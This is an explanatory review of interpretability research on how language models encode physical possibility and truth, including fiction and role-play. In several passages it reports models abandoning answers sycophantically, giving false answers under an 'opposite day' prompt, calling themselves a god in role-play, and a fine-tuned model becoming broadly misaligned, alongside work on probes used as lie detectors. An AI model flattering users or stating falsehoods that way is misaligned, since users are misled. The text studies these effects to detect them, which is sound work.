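Every model in the English test scored below chance on the guest-and-medication type, and the best reached only 43 per cent. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Scores on the other comparisons generally rose, but no model of any size ever scored above chance on this one.

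In an earlier study that Lepori and colleagues build on, however, Hu and two other researchers found that the probabilities models assign do separate impossible events from nonsensical ones and broadly follow people's ratings of how likely events are. These findings are compatible because the two sets of sentences differ. Hu's sentences vary the category without adding misleading word associations, so the probabilities follow the usual order (ice, snow, fire, yesterday). In the guest-and-medication pairs, word association works against possibility and has the stronger effect. A sentence's probability therefore carries information about what is possible, mixed with many other influences. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports a similar problem for grammar, using test sentences that range from odd but well-formed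 ones to strings such as "of glass water cold".

The papers also define their terms differently. Kauf and Michaelov call it impossible for a laptop to buy a teacher. Lepori and colleagues class the same sentence as nonsensical, because "buy" requires a living buyer. By Lepori and colleagues' definitions, the sentence pairs behind the dispute test a rule about what kinds of things can perform an action, and none of them violates physics. The boundary between impossible and nonsensical is debatable, since a fairy tale could easily include a laptop that has its own money.

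### Finding a direction for impossibility

Lepori and colleagues suspected that the hidden states might distinguish the categories more reliably than the probabilities do. They took pairs of sentences that differ only in category, such as chilling a drink with ice and with fire, and recorded the hidden state at the final full stop, where the model has read the whole sentence. They then subtracted one hidden state from the other and averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

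$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(h_k^{\text{likely}} - h_k^{\text{impossible}}\right)$$

The result is a *difference vector*, a direction that runs from impossible events towards likely ones. Subtraction removes whatever the two sentences share, such as the topic of drinks, and averaging reduces the quirks of any one pair. To classify a new pair with hidden states $h_a$ and $h_b$, they projected both onto the vector and labelled $a$ as the likely event if

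$$\bar{v}^\top h_a > \bar{v}^\top h_b$$

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers. If "ice" gives $(4, 1)$ and "fire" gives $(1, 2)$, their difference is $(3, -1)$. If baking a cake in an oven gives $(2, 5)$ and baking it in a freezer gives $(1, 2)$, their difference is $(1, 3)$. The average of the two differences is $\bar{v} = (2, 1)$. In a new pair, a glass falls to the floor, $(3, 4)$, or to the ceiling, $(2, 5)$. The floor scores $2 \times 3 + 1 \times 4 = 10$ and the ceiling $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 = 9$, so the method correctly picks the floor as likely. A score of 9 does not by itself mean "impossible", because the method ranks the two sentences against each other.

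They built six such vectors, one for each pair of categories, and chose the best layer for each by testing on held-out sentences. The sentences came from Hu's earlier study, which estimated that the four categories appear about equally often in ordinary text, so rarity alone is unlikely to separate them.

The more demanding test used sentences from three other studies. In the original set, the impossible events broke physical laws (baking a cake in a freezer), and the nonsensical ones put an abstract noun where an object should be (baking a cake inside a sigh). The new sentences included biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings, and the sentences from the dispute over probability in which inanimate things buy or discover something. A vector that captured only the fact that freezers don't bake cakes would fail on the sentence about wings.

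In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors on average matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison these sets allowed. They also did better than random directions and *principal components*, the directions along which hidden states vary most in ordinary text. Brown University's press release on the study, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?*, reports accuracy of about 85 per cent on the hardest distinction, between unlikely and impossible events.

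The difference vectors also worked where probability had failed. Probability systematically ranked "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" above the same sentence with "traveller", while the vectors reliably ranked the traveller sentence higher. The vectors also distinguished "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", so they respond to more than the individual words. Principal components ranked the microscope pair correctly but failed on the reversal, while probability did the opposite.

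These models therefore encode information about what is possible that their word predictions do not always reflect. Gemma-2-9B, one of the five, gave the medication a higher probability than the guest in 83 per cent of pairs, so judging it by its probabilities alone would underestimate what it encodes.

### Which distinctions come first

Results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. These models' probabilities separated likely from nonsensical events better than their difference vectors did. Lepori and colleagues take this to mean that the smaller models have no single direction covering both kinds of nonsense (the lifeless buyer and the cake inside a sigh).

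The break at 2 billion parameters is imprecise. Four of the six smaller models are versions of GPT-2, from 2019, and all five larger models are much newer, so better training data could explain part of the gap. Age can't be the only difference, though, because Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 each have a model on each side of the break.

Lepori and colleagues found that these distinctions appear in the same order from smaller models to larger ones, from early to late training in OLMo-2-7B, and from a model's first layers to its later ones. Models first separate nonsense from everything else, then likely events from impossible ones, then likely from unlikely ones, and finally unlikely from impossible ones. Young children also struggle to tell unlikely events from impossible ones.

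Because of this order across layers, a researcher who probes only an early layer might find that the cold flame looks much like snow, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two. The order also suggests that detecting nonsense is a different and easier task than judging what is physically possible. Patterns in which nouns go with which verbs may be enough to rule out "yesterday" as a way to chill a drink, but they help less with snow and fire, since people use both.

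### Agreement with people's judgements

People don't always agree on what is impossible, and a good encoding should reflect their doubts. Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three of the vectors: likely–unlikely, unlikely–impossible and impossible–nonsensical. From these three numbers, $x$, they predicted how people would answer. When people had to choose between "possible" and "impossible", the prediction amounts to

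$$p(\text{possible}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to people's answers on all the other sentences in the set. They fitted a second version to sentence probability alone. The table gives some of their examples, with Gemma-2-9B as the model.

| "Someone is about to…" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability | People who answered "possible" |
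|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |

The three sentences about staying awake differ only in one common word (hours, days or years). Sentence probability barely distinguishes them, and the prediction based on it ranks five days as more possible than five hours. The prediction based on the vectors puts all three in the right order and is least certain where people disagree, though it overestimates how possible five years is.

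These examples are hand-picked, but the vectors also predicted people's answers better than the alternatives did across three full sets of sentences. The alternatives included random directions and principal components that also supplied three numbers, so the advantage doesn't come just from having more inputs than probability provides. Still, the formula was fitted to human answers, so the 67 per cent is its output rather than the model's own estimate. The results show that the projections contain the information needed to predict people's judgements.

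In Brown University's press release, Lepori says the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The examples about staying awake support this best, because it is hard to see how loose word association would produce that order. But a model can encode that an event is impossible without encoding why. A difference vector captures that the cold flame is impossible, but researchers would have to look elsewhere in the network for any representation of heat.

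### Impossible events and events that are hard to picture

To find out what the three vectors track, Lepori and colleagues compared the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences. The likely–unlikely vector correlated well with how probable people thought an event was, and less with their other ratings. The unlikely–impossible vector, which matters most for physics, was harder to interpret because it correlated with likelihood, how easily people could picture the sentence, whether it made sense and whether it was grammatical.

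Projections onto the impossible–nonsensical vector correlated selectively with how easily people could form a mental image of a sentence, and with whether it made them think of physical objects or places. For example, people can picture someone trying to chill a drink over a fire, but not someone trying to chill it with yesterday. Lepori and colleagues suggest that people may themselves distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones by trying to imagine them, an idea with a long history in philosophy.

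A simpler explanation for this result is that the vector measures only how concrete the nouns are. If so, it wouldn't show that models separate imaginable violations of physics, such as a glass falling upward, from strings of words that describe nothing. The nonsensical sentences used to make the vector all use something abstract, such as a sigh, where the verb needs something concrete. A measure of concreteness would therefore separate "freezer" from "sigh", and it would also correlate with how easy an event is to picture. The three outside sets can't rule this out, because none of them contains both impossible and nonsensical events. One test would be to compare the vector's values for nonsense made entirely of concrete words, such as a laptop buying a teacher, with its values for impossible events, such as a cake baking in a freezer.

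### Whether the directions affect what a model writes

A model can encode information without using it, as the pendulum network did with energy, which it encoded perfectly. The difference vectors therefore also need a causal test. In a preliminary one, Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B along these vectors while the models completed 30 sentence openings. Without steering, Gemma completed "Someone measured the furniture using a" with a tape measure or a ruler. Steering towards the impossible produced a telescope and a microscope, and steering towards nonsense produced "word" and "team".

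Other completions were less convincing. Llama had someone hit a ball with a hammer, a bat or a club when steered towards nonsense, and treat a wound using a "bottle" when steered towards the impossible.

To measure the effect of steering, they calculated how improbable each completion was under the unsteered model. Completions were generally least improbable without steering, and became more so with the "unlikely", "impossible" and "nonsensical" vectors, in that order, as expected if the vectors do what their names suggest. But the comparison was with no steering, and a large push in almost any direction can make a model write strange things. The vectors may also differ in length, in which case the same multiplier would push the model harder with some than with others. Steering along random vectors of equal length would help separate these explanations.

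Stronger causal evidence comes from a larger model, on a related property. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) built directions for plausibility and logical validity in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, again from differences between averages. Steering along either direction had close to full effect on the model's judgements in late layers and almost none in early layers. Plausibility here means whether a statement is true, which is not quite the same as whether an event could happen. The two directions also appeared to partly overlap, so a direction named after one property may also represent another. This could be true of the unlikely–impossible vector too, since it correlates with many different ratings.

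### Different kinds of physical violation

Lepori and colleagues treat "impossible" as one category, but events can break the laws of physics in many ways. For example, a ball could pass through a wall, a coin could vanish under a cup, or a glass could fall upwards. A model might have one signal that covers all of these or a separate signal for each law. It might also miss some types of violation, and this would not show in an average accuracy of 85 per cent. For future work, Lepori and colleagues propose a controlled set of sentences with different types of violation, in the spirit of research on how hard people think various magic spells would be.

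The closest tests so far are on models that learn from video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) trained probes to separate possible from impossible clips and reported separate results for objects that vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. For all three, the probes began to succeed about a third of the way through the network. The paper suggests that the models may process all three in the same way, but success at a similar depth is weak evidence for that. A more direct test would be to train a probe on vanishing objects and check whether it also works on jumping ones.

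Results are weaker on harder clips. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) used IntPhys2, a benchmark that also includes solid objects passing through obstacles. Probes on the video model V-JEPA2-G separated possible from impossible events with only about 58 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Probes for the clips' visual appearance reached about 98 per cent. Neither result is strong evidence about language models, which learn physics from descriptions and can read a violation stated outright, while a video model has to detect it.

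A language version of the test could mostly reuse existing methods. Researchers could build a difference vector from sentences about solid objects passing through walls and check whether it also identifies a sentence about a glass falling upwards. They should also test larger models. The largest model that Lepori and colleagues tested has 13 billion parameters, while today's models can have more than a trillion, according to Brown University.

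Another useful test would put the same sentence in different contexts. The test sentences stand alone, so nothing suggests that "The glass fell to the ceiling" should be judged by any laws but our world's. If the text has already explained that objects fall upwards, the projection might move towards "likely", which would mean that the vector tracks what fits the described world. If the projection doesn't change but the model correctly predicts shards on the ceiling, the model is tracking both our laws and the story's.

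## Whether facts about the world and facts within fiction are encoded alike

"Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is true in our world, while "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within J. R. R. Tolkien's fantasy novel *The Lord of the Rings*. Lepori and colleagues' vectors concern whether an event could happen, not whether a claim is true in its own domain. If a model encodes real-world and fictional truth in the same way, it represents at least one property alike in fact and fiction. To find out, researchers look for *truth directions*, which are directions in the hidden states that separate true statements from false ones.

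### Probes that carry over from fact to fiction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five kinds of truth.

| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
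| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong |

The researchers used 4,000 ethical examples and about 1,200 statements of each of the other kinds, half true and half false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the non-ethical statements, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand. Some false versions add "not", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", while others change a detail, as in "Captain America's real name is Tony Stark", so a probe can't succeed just by detecting negation.

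Ying and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They averaged its layer 33 hidden states over each statement and trained one probe for each kind of truth. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth it was trained on and also worked well on the other four. A probe trained only on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical claims. Probes also transferred well between empirical and fictional claims, so one trained on facts such as boiling points and capital cities could distinguish true from false claims about the plots of famous novels and films. Truth about the world and truth within fiction therefore can't lie along perpendicular directions.

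The result is something of a best case because the researchers chose the layer and the type of probe based on how well probes transferred between these same kinds of truth. Transfer could be weaker in other layers.

### Why similar probes can look unrelated

The usual way to compare two probes is to calculate the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most pairs of truth probes it was close to zero, even for the definitional and empirical ones. Other researchers had taken such results as evidence that models have several distinct notions of truth. Ying and colleagues instead weighted the cosine by how the hidden states vary:

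$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probes' weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the expression is the correlation between those scores. Its value is 1 when the two probes give every test statement the same score, even if their weights differ.

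Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But their weighted cosine is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98$, because the second number hardly varies and the probes' opposite weights on it barely affect their scores. In Llama-3.3-70B, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers, but most of the variation in these data lies along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights in the other directions make little difference to its scores, but the ordinary cosine counts them in full.

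Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found an $R^2$ above 0.93 in three models, at several layers and on subjects other than truth. They also derived the relationship. Let $s$ be the gap between the average scores that a probe gives to true and false statements, divided by the typical spread of scores within each group. If those scores follow a bell curve and the two groups are equally large, then

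$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $w_B$ is the best possible probe for the test data, and that probe separates the two groups very well. Both formulas rise steeply at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. When $s = 1$, the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. When $s = 2$, they are 0.71 and 0.92.

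Researchers still need labelled examples from the second domain to train $w_B$ before they can use the weighted cosine. It also works less well for directions built by subtracting averages ($R^2 = 0.79$), such as Lepori and colleagues' vectors. Still, it can prevent a serious mistake. A researcher who compared a probe for "broken" in news reports with one for "broken" in fantasy might get an ordinary cosine near zero and wrongly conclude that the model encodes the two separately.

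### Common directions and separate ones

Two domains can share a truth direction even if a probe trained on one transfers poorly to the other. Suppose that being true shifts a statement's hidden state by $(1, 2)$ in one domain and by $(1, -2)$ in another. A probe that learned the first shift as its weights would score true statements in the second domain lower than false ones, because $1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2) = -3$. The direction $(1, 0)$ would still separate true from false statements in both domains.

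Ying and colleagues found that probes for the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes did no better on a dataset where the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements count as lies. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one.

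The joint probe's success doesn't by itself establish a common encoding, because one probe can work on two domains that encode truth in unrelated directions. For example, if truth shifts hidden states by $(1, 0)$ in one domain and by $(0, 1)$ in another, the probe $(1, 1)$ works on both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be mixtures of this kind. The joint probe also can't be tracking literal truth alone, since it has to rank true statements as lies when the prompt asks for dishonesty. The direct transfer between empirical and fictional claims is better evidence that they share an encoding, because a mixture of unrelated directions would not produce it.

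To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used *concept erasure*, which removes information about a chosen property from hidden states. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction and trained another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave a series of perpendicular directions that each worked across domains. The first was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the domain. They then removed directions shared by only some domains, including several common to definitional, empirical and fictional claims. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

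They also used LEACE, which changes hidden states as little as possible while making the average for true statements equal to the average for false ones. After that, no linear probe can tell the two groups apart. Erasing one kind of truth left probes for the other kinds almost as accurate in their own domains. When probes trained on one of those other kinds were tested on another, they failed for some pairs and still worked for others. Ying and colleagues concluded that different kinds of truth are encoded along overlapping sets of directions, and that most directions are shared by several kinds but not all.

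If one encoding survives the erasure of another, the two are not identical, but they could still be very similar. Suppose truth shifts hidden states by $(4, 0)$ for fictional claims and by $(4, 1)$ for empirical ones, so the two shifts have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Erasing fictional truth removes the first coordinate, but a probe can still read empirical truth from the second if that coordinate varies little for other reasons. The erasure results are therefore compatible with a code for truth that is mostly shared between fact and fiction, with a small part specific to each.

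### Which directions change the model's answers

One might expect the most general truth direction to have the most effect on what a model says. Ying and colleagues found the opposite when they steered a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer $a^+$ with a wrong answer $a^-$ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

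$$\mathrm{diff}(q) = \log P(a^+ \mid q) - \log P(a^- \mid q)$$

for each question $q$. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These are small effects, equivalent to making the correct answer about 5 per cent more likely, or 7 per cent less likely, relative to the wrong one. They were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer.

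Perhaps models encode a general truth direction without using it, just as the pendulum network encoded energy without using it. But the general direction in this experiment also had to cover sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy harmed factual answers even more. Ying and colleagues think this mixture explains the result. A direction that covered only empirical and fictional claims might do better.

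The questions were also all about the real world. Researchers could test whether the model uses a common code in both domains by steering it along a direction learned from empirical claims while it answers questions about Frodo. Without such a test, the evidence for a common code of truth consists of readout and transfer, with no equivalent of swapping.

### Where fictional claims sit among the others

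A model may represent fiction separately from fact even if true and false claims differ in the same way in both domains. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared four groups of statements in 16 open models. True statements about the real world, false statements about it, and statements about made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", had similar hidden states. Statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", formed a separate cluster.

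This is compatible with the transfer that Ying and colleagues found. Suppose that every fictional claim has the same extra amount $c$ in its hidden state. For any probe $w$,

$$w^\top(h_{\text{true}} + c) > w^\top(h_{\text{false}} + c) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad w^\top h_{\text{true}} > w^\top h_{\text{false}}$$

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements within a test set, so $c$ does not affect it. A probe could rank every true claim about Frodo above every false one and still score them all below a true claim about the boiling point of water. This difference in scores can matter in practice. *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, describes a lie detector that flagged fiction until its training data included fiction as examples of honesty.

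A common truth direction plus a separate shift for fiction looks much like one encoding with a reality signal, but the shift may reflect subject matter instead of reality status. Statements about Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, may cluster with other fictional statements because they concern cartoons and fantasy. Dies and colleagues checked whether spelling could explain the cluster. They found that the hidden states for fictional statements were closest to those for factual statements in the domain where the fictional names looked most unusual. This makes spelling an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out subject matter. Claims from realistic novels would be a better test, since they share most of their vocabulary with news reports.

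The truth value of a fictional claim is also debatable. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that probes need a third option besides true and false. They define a statement as true for a model if what the model has learned supports it enough, false if it supports the opposite enough, and neither if it doesn't support either enough. They trained a separate probe for each category and found that models do not encode truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that "neither" has its own signal. Their examples of "neither" use made-up names, which a model cannot have learned anything about.

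By that definition, the claim about Frodo should count as true, because a lot of text supports it. Dies and colleagues, who adopted the same type of probe, label all fictional claims "neither" because such claims have no truth value in the real world, while Ying and colleagues label the claim about Frodo true. A probe can learn any of these labellings if the hidden states contain the information, so its success doesn't show which labelling the model uses.

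### Claims that take several steps to check

These fictional claims are all short, and a model can check each by recalling a single fact. Truth directions become less reliable when checking takes more work. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". It worked almost perfectly on these from layer 4, but up to about layer 10 it ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards, because it had learned something that depends on whether a sentence contains "not". In the middle layers it handled both kinds of statement.

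Even in later layers, probes that worked on simple facts did much worse on statements about how many cities in a list of five are in Germany. A probe trained on the counting statements themselves reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the hidden states did contain some of the information. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Claims about physical events in a story may be more like these counting and arithmetic statements than like claims about capital cities. To judge "the glass is in pieces", a model may have to combine the drop, the height and the stone floor.

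The researchers also tried putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement, and probes they had trained on the bare statements then did much worse in some layers. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were nearly perpendicular by the ordinary cosine. That measure can be misleading, but the loss of accuracy doesn't depend on it.

Ying and colleagues presented both empirical and fictional claims as replies to "Please tell me a fact", which limits what the transfer between fact and fiction can show. In that factual frame, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" reads like a line from an encyclopaedia article about Tolkien. A probe trained on such statements may not work on the novel itself, where the journey is part of a narrative, especially since truth readings can shift during a conversation.

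### Shared truth without shared physics

Even a truth direction that worked perfectly in every frame would not establish a shared representation of physical events. Suppose a model's hidden state for a claim about a glass is

$$h \approx t\,w + b\,u_f$$

where $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if it is false, and $b$ is 1 if it describes the glass as broken and −1 if it describes it as whole. The truth direction $w$ is the same in every frame, but the direction for breakage, $u_f$, depends on the frame $f$. If $w$ is perpendicular to every $u_f$, a truth probe transfers perfectly from news to fantasy. But if the two breakage directions are also perpendicular to each other, a probe for "broken" still fails to transfer.

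Knowing only that a claim about a glass is true isn't enough to tell whether the glass broke, because a true claim can describe either outcome. "The glass shattered" is true of the waiter's glass on the marble and false of the wizard's glass on the cushion, while "the glass stayed whole" is true only of the wizard's.

Memorization could also explain the transfer. Tolkien's plot appears in many summaries and reviews, often in the same kind of plain sentence used to state boiling points. A direction that tracks whether a claim agrees with text the model has learned would work for both, even if the model did not represent Mordor as a place or Frodo's journey as a physical event.

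"Peter Pan can fly", a statement from Ying and colleagues' data, is a useful test because it is true in the story but physically impossible. If a model represents the two properties separately, a truth probe should rank this sentence above "Peter Pan cannot fly", and a vector for physical possibility should rank it below. However, the model could have memorized facts about a famous character. A new story in which a wizard's glass falls would rule this out, because the model would have to infer which claims are true from the drop and the floor.

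## What a story or a role changes in a model's encoding of facts

Researchers found truth directions using statements that stood alone or followed a request for a fact. In a novel or a role-play, a false claim comes with pages of text that support it. If that text changed how a model encodes facts in general, a story about a glass that falls upwards could affect the model's later answers about real glasses. Researchers have looked for this kind of change in experiments with conversations, stories and historical characters, and at first sight their results conflict.

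### Following a fact through a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and simple facts about the model itself. Topic questions covered the subject of a particular conversation. They gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. This let them see how the model encodes both the true and false answers, regardless of which it would have chosen.

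They trained a probe on the generic questions to tell true answers from false ones. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the true and false answers, the *margin* over a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

The margin is positive when true answers score higher overall and negative when false answers do. Suppose that "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 when the question is whether sound travels through a vacuum, a difference of 5. When the question is whether anyone lives inside the sun, "No" scores 1 and "Yes" scores −3, a difference of 4, so the margin is 5 + 4 = 9. If a conversation changes the two scores for the sun question to −1 and 2, that difference becomes −3 and the margin falls to 2. The margin is still positive even though the false answer now scores higher on the sun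 question, so it helps that Lampinen and colleagues report generic and topic questions separately.

A probe like this may track the answer the model is supposed to give, because that is normally the true one. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. They added two examples, including one in which the model says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. Gemma mostly complied, and its accuracy on general science questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent. The margin also turned negative, so the probe had been following the expected answer. They therefore trained a new probe on answers from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so it had to score the true answer higher even when the model was supposed to give the false one. This controls for only one way of changing the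 expected answer, and a role may change it differently.

### Roles and stories

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the model's side, and used the new probe to measure the margins. In one, a published conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end of both, the margin for topic questions had become negative, while the margin for generic questions had stayed roughly the same. Gemma's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on general science was still 95 per cent after each conversation, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero.

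The probe's results on generic questions stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the layer where it worked best on such questions, including after these conversations. But the pattern was similar across the later layers, and the model still answers 95 per cent of science questions correctly, so it has clearly kept its general knowledge of facts.

The changes could also reverse quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the encoding of the topic questions flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Adding one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers undid much of the change from the chakra conversation. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is fitting its encoding to a role while its underlying knowledge stays the same. The speed of the reversals supports this conclusion, since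 a model that had lost a fact could hardly recover it one message later.

Explicit stories changed the margin much less than the role-play conversations did. In one test, a user asks for science fiction and the model replies with a story about a civilisation inside the sun. The margin on topic questions was almost the same after the story as before it. A second story, about a language model named Gemma that becomes conscious, changed the margin somewhat more. The second test is more informative because its story shares a subject with the consciousness conversation, and because a civilisation inside the sun is so absurd that a model might treat it as false however it is framed.

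These results suggest that Gemma can read or write a claim in a story without encoding the claim as true afterwards. They count against the idea that a model encodes all events the same way, without marking which are real, because the story's events would then affect its answers about the real world. However, the evidence comes from only two stories, and the researchers asked their questions after each story had ended, when the model was answering as an assistant again. Partway through a story, when a character is speaking, the encoding might look more like the one in a role-play. The researchers also didn't ask about events within the story. A fuller test of the wizard's glass would ask both whether the glass in the story broke and whether a real glass would break, and compare the hidden states at the two answers.

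A role can also change the effect of steering. The researchers found a separate direction, just before the answer, that made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakra conversation, steering along the same direction made it more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras, but this reversal didn't happen after the consciousness conversation. A direction tested only on short prompts may therefore have a quite different effect in a long role-play. This experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction, because the probe reads that direction after the answer is in place.

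### Characters with outdated beliefs

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) reached a different conclusion using characters from the past. They gave models 15 personas: ten historical people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on matched topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin's beliefs include the claim that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", a substance that physicists once thought filled space. Because all the statements are false, their truth can't explain a difference in how a model encodes the two groups.

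The researchers compared several ways of creating a persona. Prompting describes the character's identity, period, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. *Fine-tuning*, which changes the model's weights through further training, used 300 answers written in character. Character training goes deeper, first teaching the model to choose answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview over its usual answers, then training it on the character's descriptions of themselves.

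They trained the probe on 1,600 plain statements, half of them true, and read the hidden state at the last token of each test statement, which they placed in the user's message. To compare models, they rescaled each raw score $s$:

$$z = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{false}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{true}}$ are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements, so 0 is typical of a false statement and 1 of a true one.

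When prompted to play a persona, Llama 3.3 70B took on its identity in every sampled answer. But the prompt lowered the raw truth scores of every kind of statement, including simple facts. In a middle layer, scores fell by 0.91 for the persona's beliefs and by 1.88 for false claims the persona would have rejected. The persona's beliefs therefore fell less than the other false claims, but they didn't move towards the truth. In Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, the changes for the two groups differed by only 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1.

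Fine-tuning raised Llama's scores for the persona's beliefs by 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. The starting score was presumably that high because claims that educated people once accepted sound more plausible than ordinary falsehoods. True statements that the persona would have accepted scored 0.86. By comparison, scores for false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 in a version of Llama that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice.

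The researchers also tested whether a model would stand by a claim. They wrote one of the persona's beliefs into the conversation as if the model had said it, then replied that many experts disagree. In a separate test, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. The table compares fine-tuning with character training. "Gap" is how much more the scores rose for the persona's beliefs than for false claims the persona would have rejected.

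| Measure | Fine-tuning | Character training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in Llama, with a retrained probe | −0.03 | 0.20 |
| Gap in Qwen, with a retrained probe | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gap in Qwen, with the original probe | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs defended when challenged, Llama | 14.2% | 62.3% |
| Beliefs defended when challenged, Qwen | 17.3% | 41.6% |
| Beliefs used in later reasoning, Llama | 34.5% | 70.1% |
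| Beliefs used in later reasoning, Qwen | 26.4% | 53.8% |

Prompted models defended the persona's beliefs even less often than fine-tuned ones. Politeness may be part of why models give way, since the description of Darwin calls for modesty. It can't be the whole explanation, because 65 per cent of the time fine-tuned models defended true statements that the persona accepted. Often the model withdrew the claim and kept speaking in character.

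The behavioural difference between fine-tuning and character training is large in both models. The probe evidence is less secure, because the ranking in Qwen depends on whether the probe is retrained. Sturgeon and colleagues prefer retrained probes because character training rotates the truth direction, and further checks on both models supported a real shift towards truth. Deep character training probably changes what a model encodes as true to some extent, while a prompt mostly changes what the model outputs.

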